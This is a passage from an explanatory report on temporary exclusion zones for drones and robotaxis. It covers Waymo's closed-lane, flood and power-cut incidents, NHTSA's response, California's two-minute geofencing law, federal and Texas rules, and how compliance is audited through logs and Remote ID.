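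Several remedies would change the rule itself. Savino proposes a service that lets approved operators ask, in real time, whether a flight would enter a moving zone. But each refusal helps reveal the zone's position. A user could find a parked convoy in a 10-by-10-mile area by testing about 120 points. About 20 more queries would trace the edge of its zone and locate the convoy to within about 100 feet. To reduce this risk, the service could limit queries, vet users and give answers for large blocks of airspace, though larger blocks would close more sky. Such a service could work for a few police departments and large fleets, but not for the general public.

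Savino also suggests a safe harbor, under which the government would not punish operators who had coordinated their flights with an FAA contact beforehand. This would reveal no positions and would be fairer to careful pilots. But it would work only if the contact answered, which the news organizations' experience makes doubtful, and a fleet with hundreds of flights a day would need to file automatically. A third proposal is to match the level of secrecy to the sensitivity of the operation, so that agencies would hide a nuclear convoy but announce less sensitive movements.

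Youngblood recommended smaller zones. Reducing the radius from 3,000 feet to 500 would shrink the zone around each vehicle to one thirty-sixth of its area and greatly reduce accidental violations. But a pilot still couldn't identify an unmarked car at 500 feet.

A better rule would require the agents to act first, because they know where their vehicles are and can often detect the drone. They could use its Remote ID signal to find the operator and order the drone to leave, and the operator would commit an offense only by refusing. For an autonomous drone, the signal would also need to lead agents to the company's duty desk. Some small drones don't broadcast Remote ID, and an attacker would switch it off, so agents would still need their power to stop a drone that poses a credible threat.

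None of these remedies is in force. The FAA's proposal on fixed sites, which Inman, LeBeau and Perry (2026) summarize, would not settle the rules for moving vehicles. Autonomy Global's *Roving No‑Drone Zones or Rogue Authority* argues that any expansion of federal powers to stop drones should come from Congress, not from an FAA security notice. Congress could also require the FAA to give operators a way to find out about a zone before it punishes anyone for entering it.

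## How have driverless cars responded to closures and emergencies?

When a closure is missing from a driverless car's data, the car may still detect the cones or patrol car at the edge of the closure. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company runs driverless rides in 15 US metropolitan areas. In 2026 its cars drove into closed freeway lanes and a flooded road. They have also stopped in streets where ambulances and fire engines needed to pass, most seriously during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025.

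Many of the details come from recall reports. In the US, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and explain how it will fix the problem. Waymo owns its cars and can update their software and maps, so a recall needn't take them off the road. Because Waymo writes its own reports, they are good evidence that an event happened, but they may leave out events the company thought unimportant.

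### Two ways to learn of a closure

A robotaxi can detect a closure when its cameras, radar and laser scanners pick up a cone or a sign. The software then has to recognize the object, work out which lane or ramp it closes, and put the closure ahead of other goals, such as keeping away from another vehicle. A mistake at any step can take the car through the closure. Sensors need no advance notice, but they work only at fairly close range, and a car at 65 miles an hour covers 100 meters in about three and a half seconds.

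The car can also learn of a closure from its company. Waymo can change the map that its cars use, keep the whole fleet off certain roads or out of certain weather, and direct cars to pull over. Its remote assistance staff can respond to a request for help from a single car. These measures can keep a car away from a closure that its sensors would have missed, if the company learns of the closure in time. Road agencies' work zone feeds can supply planned closures, but not a police roadblock that was just set up.

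### Closed freeway lanes

In Phoenix, one Waymo car on April 11, 2026, and five on April 19 drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Road crews had planned the closures in advance, so Waymo could have put them on the map, and the cars' cameras should have caught the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognize and respond to closures.

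On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes where crews were working. They drove between the cones that marked the closed lane. Waymo stopped its freeway service the next day, and SFist (2026) reported that the pause covered several cities.

Waymo told NHTSA that the Bay Area entries happened because the software failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. These causes need different fixes, since better recognition wouldn't help a car that identified the cones but swerved between them to avoid a slow truck. The recall report doesn't specify the other hazards or how many of the seven cars had each problem.

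Seven entries in one day also show how a fleet differs from a group of human drivers. Cars with the same software are likely to repeat a mistake wherever they meet the same conditions, whereas seven people would each have to make it separately. Waymo estimated that all 3,871 cars in the recall had the defect. The similarity can also help the company. Once one car has entered, the company knows the next may do the same and can close the lane on the map for all of them.

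Waymo decided on the recall on June 8 and began updating the software on June 16. The remedy had several parts:

- better recognition of freeway construction zones;
- a higher priority for construction zones over other hazards;
- a lower speed when the car detects that it may be in such a zone;
- a better response to emergency vehicles there;
- changes in Waymo's operations to identify planned construction zones and keep cars out of them;
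- more remote assistance for a car that gets in anyway.

The last item matters because no recognition software catches every closure, and a car that has entered a lane full of workers needs a way out. Waymo began resuming freeway service on June 25, before the last cars received the update on June 29. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) dates the resumption to late July, which may be when service returned for riders in Los Angeles.

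The remedy did not solve the problem. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, followed by three on November 9. On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

The next day a Waymo encountered a moving closure on Interstate 280. California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break, in which a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, for instance while a crew clears debris. The Waymo tried to pass and briefly drove onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it. Like the secret zones around federal vehicles, a traffic break has no published position, but drivers can see it. Hogan wrote in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that his first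 traffic break confused him too, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car. The software needs a similar default for police behavior it can't interpret.

On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. The DMV called the repeated entries an "imminent hazard" to public safety. Its spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the entries happened after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed May 18. To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Waymo then also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

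Waymo filed a second freeway recall on November 19, this time for 4,488 cars. The cars are staying off freeways while Waymo works on a remedy. Waymo said that none of the incidents in this recall caused a collision or an injury.

The reports don't show whether the June update reduced the rate of entries. They list 13 entries on three days in the spring and 11 incidents over about 40 days in the autumn, but the spring report also mentions "other events" without counting them, and neither report gives the miles driven on freeways.

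### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40-mile-an-hour speed limit. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio, Texas. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

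The car already had the information it needed from its sensors, so more data about the flood would not necessarily have changed this outcome. The software slowed the car for possible deep water on a faster road when it should have stopped it. The report mentions no official closure of the road, and a flood often arrives before anyone puts up a barrier.

As an interim fix, Waymo, rather than the car, excluded places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It did this from the day of the incident, using weather controls and map changes. The recall covered 3,791 cars. NHTSA noted in its acknowledgement that the final remedy was still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

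Exclusion is a reasonable first step because the car doesn't have to judge water depth, which people often get wrong. But it interrupts a lot of service. In May, Waymo suspended all rides in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather. SFist also linked the suspension to cars driving into flooded areas, two weeks after the recall, which suggests the first exclusions may have been too narrow.

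### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco. More than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, according to the local transportation authority's (SFCTA) summary of a March 2026 hearing by city supervisors. Waymo eventually suspended its service.

People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and first responders moved at least two of them. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

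Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and that they crossed more than 7,000 of them on the day of the power cut. Sometimes a car asks remote assistance staff to confirm that its choice is safe, and it may have to wait for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment as a precaution. During the power cut, so many cars asked at about the same time that a backlog formed.

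A backlog of requests from cars can build up quickly. Waymo hasn't disclosed its staffing, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose 20 staff can each answer one request a minute. On a normal day, cars send 5 requests a minute, and nobody waits long. If a power cut raises this to 30 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request will take 30 minutes to reach the front.

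Waymo could clear this backlog by adding staff or reducing the number of requests. Doubling the staff to 40 would clear it in an hour if requests kept coming at 30 a minute. Halving the requests to 15 a minute would clear it in two hours with the original 20 staff. Reducing requests costs less in the long run, because a company can't keep twice the staff it normally needs waiting for the next power cut. But the example understates the problem, because it assumes that a delayed car doesn't affect the others. In a city, a car waiting at an intersection holds up the traffic behind it, and any Waymos in that traffic may then need help too.

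Waymo told the supervisors that the surge had also slowed answers on its hotline for first responders. City officials complained that the company took almost an hour to respond in one case. A police officer calling about a car blocking the street could therefore be waiting behind hundreds of less urgent requests from other cars.

Waymo apologized at the hearing. It has since sent its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark intersections more decisively, trained its hotline staff further and set up a triage system to handle the most urgent problems first. The first change reduces the number of requests. Triage is probably more valuable because it would move the car in front of an ambulance to the front of the line, though it adds no capacity. Waymo also agreed with the city that first responders should not have to remove its cars.

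The company did not tell the supervisors how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it has for each car, or when it would increase its capacity. Outsiders need the first figure to estimate the harm, and the other two details to judge whether the company would handle the next power cut better.

### July 4 and the Dallas explosion

Driverless cars stalled again in San Francisco on July 4, 2026, when more than 100,000 people gathered near the Golden Gate Bridge for fireworks. Traffic in the Marina District barely moved until after 1:30 a.m. Viewers reported that several Waymos had stopped working, and police confirmed that at least one driverless car was blocking traffic, according to KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4*.

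The cars were not the only cause of the gridlock. A cyclist told KTVU that he had seen no traffic control on his route, and the city's plan for dedicated bus lanes on one street had fallen through. Waymo said that its roadside team had worked quickly with local authorities to clear its vehicles. If accurate, that is a better response than in December, but the company gave no times. Elsewhere in the city that night, a Waymo carrying passengers drove over a lit firework, but nobody in the car was hurt.

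In *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*, DeLatte (2026) reported from body camera video that an empty Waymo blocked emergency crews after a gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building killed at least one person. A deputy constable had to get in and drive it away. Being able to drive the car by hand meant he didn't have to wait for the company, but moving it took an officer away from the explosion. San Francisco's officials had complained of the same problem.

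### Was there a closure to obey?

An authority had closed the road in only some of the incidents. In the rest, a perfect feed of official closures would not have helped.

| Incident | Official closure in force? | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco power cut, December 2025 | No citywide closure, though officials advised residents to stay at home and police directed traffic at some intersections | Stopped |
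| Phoenix, April 2026 | Yes, planned closures with signs at the ramps | Entered |
| San Antonio flood, April 2026 | Waymo's recall report mentions none | Slowed and entered |
| Bay Area freeways, May 2026 | Yes, lanes closed with cones | Entered |
| Dallas explosion, 2026 | An emergency scene, but it is unclear whether police had closed the road | Stopped |
| San Francisco, July 4, 2026 | KTVU mentions none where the cars stalled | Stopped |
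| US Route 101, November 2026 | Yes, an active construction closure | Entered |
| Interstate 280, November 2026 | Yes, a moving police block with no published boundary | Tried to pass |

In every freeway case, an authority had restricted the road and marked the restriction. Better data could have prevented the Phoenix entries, and perhaps those on Route 101, if the road agency had published the closures and Waymo had loaded them. Better data could not have prevented the Interstate 280 incident, where the car had to respond to what it could see.

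The cars that stopped were mostly on streets that were still open. An official message could still have helped, for example by keeping robotaxis away from the substation fire before any of them blocked a fire engine. But it would not have moved a car that was already stuck and waiting in a long backlog of requests for help. California has since required companies to act on such messages within two minutes (see the next section).

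### The regulator's letter

On July 8, 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless cars. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, described a clear pattern of interference with first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. He called the inability to detect and respond to these situations a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

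That wording matters because a company can reasonably postpone work on an extremely rare event, but if emergency scenes are an ordinary part of driving, a car that can't handle them isn't finished. Morrison asked developers to start work on the problem immediately and present their solutions at meetings by the end of the month. He named no company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* said he clearly meant Waymo.

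The letter set no technical requirement and no penalty. Morrison noted that human drivers who obstruct emergency services can face fines and even jail, but Axios found it unclear how NHTSA would punish a company for doing so. At the time, NHTSA had not opened a formal investigation into the issue and was removing rules that slow the introduction of driverless cars, though its *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* lists national performance standards and new safety guidance among the projects the agency had started.

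Waymo declined to comment to Axios. Its most relevant public action since then is the other recall it filed on November 19, which concerns intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. The recall followed a collision involving a Waymo that had followed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped, so the car seems to have started moving again once it could no longer see the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software by November 6.

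A person would normally remember the officer and keep waiting. Software needs an explicit rule for this, such as following the last instruction until the officer gives another or has clearly left. The car could fail to detect that the officer has left and keep waiting, so the rule also needs a time limit or a call to remote assistance.

A stopped school bus with its red lights flashing also closes the road, in effect, for a minute or so. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymos that stopped for a bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo updated the software, but most of the known violations happened after that, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the update had worked. On the freeways, too, new incidents followed a remedy that Waymo had already applied to its whole fleet.

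### Entering and freezing need different remedies

A driverless car that enters a closed area endangers road workers and its own passengers. To avoid this, it should recognize the closure, give it enough weight and turn away early. A car that freezes endangers other people, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance stuck behind it. It should keep moving when that is safe, or get out of the lane before it waits for help. The company also needs enough remote staff for the day when the most cars need help, and crews who can reach a stuck car quickly.

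Fixing one problem can worsen another. If Waymo programs its cars to stop whenever their software is uncertain about traffic cones, fewer will enter construction zones, but more will block the road. Programming them to proceed more readily when traffic lights are out would leave fewer cars stuck at intersections, but one may drive past a police officer it failed to detect. Waymo's response to the power cut carries some of this risk, because police were directing traffic by hand at some of the affected intersections.

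As calculated earlier, a delivery drone should usually obey a zone record even when the record is probably false, because staying out does so little harm. A driverless car can apply the same rule while it can still take another street. Once it has entered the doubtful street, stopping there may do far more harm than a late parcel. A safer rule for a car than stopping when in doubt is to avoid the street early and, if it is too late for that, to pull over where a fire engine can get past.

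Axios described the companies as choosing between improving the technology and employing more remote staff to get cars out of the way. Both are necessary. More staff would have helped during the power cut, when cars requested help faster than staff could respond. They would have done little for the Phoenix cars, which drove past the signs without recognizing them and so would not have requested help.

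Waymo's best defense is its safety record. The company reports 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 percent fewer crashes that cause injuries. If those figures hold up, a ban that sends people back to their own cars could lead to more deaths. The closed-lane incidents are also rare. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, so the 11 incidents in October and November work out to about one for every 260,000 trips. But most trips may not use a freeway, and if only one in ten did, the rate would be one for every 26,000 freeway trips. A fair comparison would also need the rate at which human drivers enter closed lanes, which the recall reports don't include.

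But crash statistics miss most of the failures described here. None of the freeway entries in the November recall caused a collision, and an ambulance that arrives 40 minutes late doesn't appear in Waymo's crash figures. The company called the November episodes "largely isolated incidents". Amy Witherite, a trial lawyer quoted by Axios in July, had already objected to that description, arguing that at some point a pattern is no longer isolated. The freeway record supports her, since the same kind of entry happened in April, May, October and November. There is less evidence on blocked roads, and it would help if Waymo published how long each stalled car stayed in the way.

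## What does California's two-minute geofencing rule require?

Since July 1, 2026, emergency officials in California have been able to order a driverless-car company to keep its cars out of an area. The company has two minutes from receiving the order to pass it on to its cars. It doesn't have to get every car out in that time, although some accounts of the law describe it that way.

The two-minute rule comes from section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code, which the legislature added in 2024 through Assembly Bill 1777. The DMV's regulations for driverless cars, adopted on April 28, 2026, repeat the requirement and tie it to the companies' permits.

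### How an official closes an area

The statute, which FindLaw publishes in full, sets out a short procedure:

1. An official notifies the company that they want to be able to send emergency geofencing messages. The company has 30 business days to give the official everything needed to send them.
2. In an emergency, the official sends a message that identifies the location by street address, intersection, coordinates or another customary method. Any commonly available means of communication will do.
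3. The message states how long the avoidance area will last at first, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency.
4. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company directs its fleet to leave or avoid the area.
5. If the emergency lasts longer than expected, an official may extend the time.

Under the statute, officials include dispatchers, police officers and first responders, among others. A patrol officer at a burning car can therefore close the street to a whole fleet, while a fire chief must ask the FAA to close the airspace above it. The statute defines an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence" that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services.

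This flexibility suits people who are busy with a fire, but if their message names only an intersection, the company has to decide whether its cars should avoid one junction or the six blocks around it, because the law sets no default radius. If the company closes 100 meters of street and the fire engines are parked 200 meters out, its cars will still drive up to them. Officials and companies could agree on a default distance when they set up the channel.

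The statute also sets no maximum duration and no procedure for ending a closure early. Under the DMV's rules, the avoidance area lasts for the initial or extended time. An official can presumably call to say that the fire is out, but a cautious company may want written confirmation.

The section covers only vehicles with no human operator inside. It exempts heavy commercial trucks from some duties, but not from the geofencing messages.

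### Directing the fleet and clearing the area

The statute requires the company to "issue direction to its fleet" within two minutes, but it sets no deadline for the cars to leave.

The DMV published draft rules for comment in April 2025, and commenters objected that its definition of an avoidance area went beyond the statute. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the agency agreed and rewrote the definition to center on the duty to issue a direction. It also narrowed its definitions of an emergency and of an emergency geofencing message to match the statute's.

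The DMV's announcement of the rules is unclear on this point. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that any driverless car already inside the zone "must exit" and that no others may enter, but later correctly describes the two-minute duty as a duty to direct the fleet. *California Just Gave First Responders a 2-Minute Kill Switch for Robotaxis* (2026), a post on the blog Live in the Future, goes further and says the cars must clear the area within 120 seconds. It concludes that the law can't work because a car in gridlock can't leave. That would be a strong objection if the law required cars to be out within two minutes, but the two-minute duty is only to direct the fleet.

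Suppose a fire captain's message reaches a company at 6:00 p.m. and closes six blocks around a burning building until 8:00. The company directs its fleet at 6:01. Five of its cars might respond like this:

| Car at 6:01 | What it does | When it is out of the area |
|---|---|---|
| Empty, parked inside | Drives to the edge | 6:03 |
| Inside, with a passenger going elsewhere | Drives out and continues by another route | 6:05 |
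| Outside, with a passenger going to an address inside | Stops short of the edge, or asks for a new destination | Never enters |
| Inside, in a line of cars behind a fire hose | Waits until the line moves | 6:40 |
| Inside, with a dead battery | Waits for a tow truck | 8:30 |

The company has met the deadline for all five cars, including the one that remains in the area after the closure ends. If it had instead sent the direction at 6:03, it would have missed the deadline, even if it had only one car inside and that car had left by 6:04.

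Writing the rule this way is defensible because a company controls when it sends an instruction, but not the traffic. A rule that punished the company for every car still inside after two minutes might encourage it to program cars to squeeze past fire engines. But a company could meet the deadline every time even if its cars respond badly to the instruction, for instance by all leaving on the same street. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that Sam Gebler, president of San Francisco's firefighters' union, has seen Waymos travel in a long line in which one confused car stops all the others.

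Two minutes is also long enough for more cars to arrive. At 25 miles an hour, a car travels about 0.8 miles (1.3 kilometers) in that time, so one that far away when the official sent the message could reach the fire before the company had to warn it. A message by phone takes longer. If the company picks up after 30 seconds, the officer needs a minute to describe the area, and the two minutes start only then, the cars may get their direction three and a half minutes after the officer dialed. The law doesn't define when a message given by phone counts as received.

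Section 38751 also doesn't cover people riding in a car or waiting for one. During an evacuation, someone without a car might be relying on a robotaxi to get out, and a message directing the fleet to avoid the neighborhood would cancel the ride. Officials who want to clear the area of people as well as cars may do better to delay the message or leave one evacuation route out of the restricted area.

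### False, doubtful and overlapping messages

Because the definition of "official" covers every police officer and dispatcher in California, it is hard for a company to know who is calling. Neither the statute nor the California DMV's rules for commercial service, set out in its *Order to Adopt*, includes a procedure for verifying the sender. The rules do require companies to certify that their vehicles meet industry standards for resisting cyberattacks and "false vehicle control commands". That protects the link to the car, but not against someone who phones the company and pretends to be a fire captain.

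The company can solve this while setting up the channel, by giving each agency a code or recording the numbers its messages will come from. If a message comes from an unknown sender, it makes sense to obey at once and then call the agency back on a published number. This meets the two-minute deadline, and a false message does little harm if the company lifts the closure after five minutes. A false message could do more harm if it covered an airport or most of downtown, so a company might have a person check unusually large areas within the two minutes.

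The law doesn't rank overlapping messages. Suppose the fire department closes several blocks until 8:00 and the police close the adjoining blocks until 10:00. The company should store the two closures separately and treat a street as closed while either one covers it. If its software merged them, it could reopen streets at 8:00 that the police still wanted closed.

The two messages are harder to reconcile when a car's only way out of the fire department's area runs through the police area, because the car must leave the first and stay out of the second. An emergency official can resolve this by telephoning the company, whose staff must be able to move the car as the official directs.

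### The telephone line and manual control

A geofencing message applies to a whole fleet, but section 38751 also gives officials ways to deal with a single car in the way. A company must run a free emergency telephone line whenever one of its cars is on a public road, and a person must answer within 30 seconds. Each car also needs a two-way voice device that connects an official standing beside it to remote staff within 30 seconds. The staff must be able to immobilize the car, let the official move it, or move it as the official directs.

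If the car has an override system that someone at the scene can use, police and firefighters must have access to it, and the company must train them to use it. Cars without a steering wheel or pedals may have no such system, so officials would depend on the remote staff.

The statute and the DMV's rules differ slightly on what the person answering the telephone must know. The statute requires situational awareness of all the company's cars on public roads, while the DMV's rules refer to awareness of "the autonomous vehicle". To tell a fire commander how many robotaxis are near a hydrant, that person would need the broader awareness the statute requires.

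San Francisco's complaint about Waymo's slow response during the December 2025 power cut shows why the legislature's 30-second limit on answering calls is useful. But meeting the limit in an emergency can take many staff. If 60 officials call over ten minutes and each call lasts five minutes, about 30 staff will be on the phone at once. A geofencing message could reduce that number, since one message can replace separate calls about each car.

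Like the two-minute rule, the other time limits apply to the company's first step:

| Duty | Time limit | What has no time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct the fleet after a message | 2 minutes | Getting the cars out |
| Answer the emergency line | 30 seconds | Moving the car |
| Answer the voice device in the car | 30 seconds | Moving the car |
| Give an official the details needed to send messages | 30 business days | Testing the channel together |
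| Forward a notice of noncompliance to the DMV | 72 hours, or 24 for a priority notice | Correcting the fault |

Under section 38751, the DMV may not renew, reinstate or expand a permit unless the company certifies that it complies with the duties on telephones, voice devices and overrides. That list does not include geofencing, but the DMV's own rules now require a company to certify that it complies with the geofencing duty as well when it applies for a new or amended permit to offer commercial service with cars and other light vehicles.

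### Notices of noncompliance and permit limits

Since July 1, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance to the company, since there is no driver to ticket. The notice includes the alleged violation, the date, time and place, the license plate, and confirmation that the car was driving itself. The officer can leave it in the car with the registration documents or send it to the company and the DMV within 72 hours. If the driving seemed dangerous, the officer can mark the notice for priority review.

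A notice is closer to a report than to a fine. It creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company may contest it, under the statute reproduced in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*. It is useful because the DMV receives a record from someone other than the company and can then ask for the car's video and sensor data.

Notices are poorly suited to enforcing the two-minute rule because they record violations by a vehicle, while section 38751 requires the company to direct its fleet. An officer who finds a robotaxi inside an avoidance area can't tell when the company sent its direction. The officer will probably have to cite something visible, such as driving past a barrier or blocking an intersection, and leave the DMV to determine whether the company met the deadline.

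The DMV's main power is to restrict a company's permit. It can shrink the fleet, bar the cars from some areas, types of road or weather, shorten their hours, or require a person in each car. Normally it must give 30 days' notice, but it can act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The company may then request a hearing within five days, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force meanwhile. To have it lifted, the company submits data showing it has fixed the problem.

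The DMV used the immediate procedure for its November freeway ban on Waymo and announced the ban six days after it took effect, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The case shows that the agency will limit a permit without waiting for a crash, but it concerned construction zones, so it doesn't show how the DMV would treat a late response to a geofencing message.

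The rules would allow the DMV to go further and immediately suspend cars with an open federal recall of their driving software. Waymo had no remedy ready when it filed its second freeway recall, so on a literal reading the DMV could have taken every recalled car in California off all roads, not just freeways.

This also makes the difference between directing a fleet and clearing an area matter less. A company that sends every direction on time may still face a permit limit if its cars keep turning up at fires, because the DMV can act on any unreasonable risk. In its April release, the agency warned that cars violating a closure could lead to restrictions or suspension "depending on the circumstances". Suspending a permit would be much easier to justify if a car drove into the area an hour after the message than if it was trapped there in gridlock.

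### Has anyone used the power?

No public record shows that an official has sent an emergency geofencing message since July 1. Live in the Future states that nobody sent one on July 4 or in the weeks that followed, but it gives no source. The lack of a record is only weak evidence that no messages were sent, because neither the statute nor the DMV's rules for commercial service require officials or companies to report them.

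San Francisco had little chance to prepare for July 4 because the law first applied on July 1. If the city had notified Waymo that day, the company would have had until about August 12 to set up the channel. An official could still have tried an ordinary phone call, since the statute doesn't expressly make the two-minute duty depend on the channel being set up.

A message sent after the fireworks probably wouldn't have helped much. More than 30 Waymos were stuck in the only parking area for the show, KQED reported, and some ran out of battery in the traffic and had to wait for tow trucks. A message sent in the early evening could have kept more cars from arriving. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state that the cars struggled with the traffic and crowds even before the show began.

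An official probably could not have justified an early message, though. A fireworks show on a date everyone knows is not a sudden, unexpected occurrence, although an ambulance stuck in the resulting traffic would be. Live in the Future lists planned events with closed areas among the triggers in the DMV's rules, but that list may come from an earlier draft, since the final rules use the statute's narrower definition.

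For Fleet Week in October, the city arranged in advance to keep Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, out of a large part of the Marina District and the Embarcadero and all of the Presidio, according to KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?*. City officials said they were applying lessons from July 4. *Tuesday Morning Topline* (Barmann, 2026) describes part of the restriction more narrowly, as a ban on Waymo pickups and drop-offs north of Lombard Street in the Marina and north of Francisco Street near the Wharf. A ban on pickups and drop-offs alone would still let cars drive through, where they could get in the way of a fire engine.

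It was the first such restriction for Fleet Week, but the city's transportation agency told KQED that the practice is common at other large events, such as the Outside Lands music festival. The city probably relied on the companies' cooperation rather than section 38751. An agreement made days ahead suits a crowd better than a two-minute order because the cars never enter the area, but it doesn't help with an unexpected event such as a gas explosion.

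### The federal bill

On July 28, 2026, U.S. Representative Kevin Mullin of California announced a bill that would create a similar system nationwide. The AV Emergency Response Coordination Act would require companies to give emergency services a response plan and run a 24-hour phone line for public officials, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026). Officials would have a process for geofencing areas during emergencies, and NHTSA would develop national emergency standards.

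Unlike California's law, the bill would let local officials send geofencing notices for major events as well as emergencies, according to The Voice's *San Francisco officials back robotaxi federal bill following Waymo incidents* (2026). That would have covered the July 4 fireworks. Neither outlet reports a deadline like California's two minutes, and Mullin may leave that to NHTSA.

Lurie and the city's fire chief support the bill. Waymo said it supports efforts to standardize how companies work with first responders, but it did not endorse this bill. A national standard would spare Waymo from building a different channel for every state. The bill provides no money for training fire and police departments, a problem Mullin has acknowledged, and the right to send messages is of little use to a small department that has never set up the channel.

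Mullin planned to introduce the bill on July 30. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and a member would have to introduce it again.

### The Texas rules

Texas relies more on plans that companies file in advance. Under Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, a company needs authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles to run driverless vehicles commercially, and it must prepare a plan that tells first responders how to reach its staff and how to move or tow a vehicle. The department's rules took effect in 2026. The department can suspend or restrict a company's authorization if its vehicles endanger the public.

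The Texas statute has no equivalent of the two-minute message. An officer in Dallas who finds a robotaxi blocking an ambulance can call the company or drive the car away, as the deputy constable did after the gas explosion, but has no statutory power to order the rest of the fleet to stay away.

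## How is compliance audited?

To show that a drone or vehicle violated a temporary exclusion zone, an auditor needs its position, the time, the boundary in force then, and proof that it had no permission to be there. Near wildfires, where people flew most of the known intruding drones by hand, this evidence comes from fire crews and detection equipment. For a delivery fleet or a robotaxi company, most of it is on the company's own servers. These records are fuller, but the auditor has more reason to check them because the company being audited keeps them.

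### What each kind of evidence can prove

A sighting by a fire crew establishes roughly when and where a drone was flying, which is reason enough to clear the airspace. But a tanker pilot who sees a drone for only a second can't identify its owner and may misjudge whether it was inside the exclusion zone.

Detection equipment gives better positions. FireRescue1 reported that the Spokane task force used radar and radio equipment. Radar detects an aircraft even if it transmits nothing, but doesn't identify it. Radio equipment picks up the signals between a drone and its controller. According to Kenji Sugahara, Oregon's aviation director, equipment at some fires can locate the drone and sometimes the ground station (DroneXL, 2026). An autonomous drone on a stored route may exchange no signals with a nearby controller, so an auditor may need radar to find it and another source to identify it.

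The drone, its controller or the pilot's app may also keep a log of positions, commands and warnings. Such a log could settle whether the drone had downloaded the zone before takeoff, a question the Palisades case left open. But the pilot or company holds the log and could edit or delete it. Commercial UAV News' *The Structural Shift Reshaping Commercial and Public Safety Drone Operations* advises operators to make their logs tamper-resistant. One method is to store with each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the previous code, so that changing an entry changes every later code. If the company sends its latest code to an outside body each day, it can't alter earlier entries without creating a mismatch.

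Conformance monitoring, a function of UTM, compares a drone's reported position with the path its operator declared. If the operator declares a corridor 100 meters wide for 2:00 to 2:10 p.m. and the drone is 130 meters from the center line at 2:06, it is 80 meters outside the corridor, and the software raises an alert. But if the FAA closes the area at 2:03, a drone that stays in its corridor follows its plan while violating the restriction, so an auditor has to compare the track with both the plan and the exclusion zones. The method also relies on the position the drone reports, so it won't reveal a faulty satellite fix.

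Company reports to regulators, such as Waymo's recall reports, can explain why a machine entered a zone, which outside equipment can't determine. But companies may leave events out of their reports, so a regulator needs a second source for at least a sample of events.

### Remote ID and its gaps

Remote ID is the nearest thing to a license plate for drones. FAA's *Drones with Standard Remote ID* lists what a drone with the built-in version broadcasts:

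- its Remote ID serial number;
- its location, altitude and velocity;
- the location and elevation of the control station;
- the time;
- its emergency status.

eCFR's *Operation of standard remote identification unmanned aircraft* requires the drone to broadcast remote identification from takeoff to shutdown, and the pilot to land as soon as practicable if the broadcast fails. Owners of older drones can instead attach a module that broadcasts the takeoff point, not the pilot's current position, so an officer who goes there may not find the pilot.

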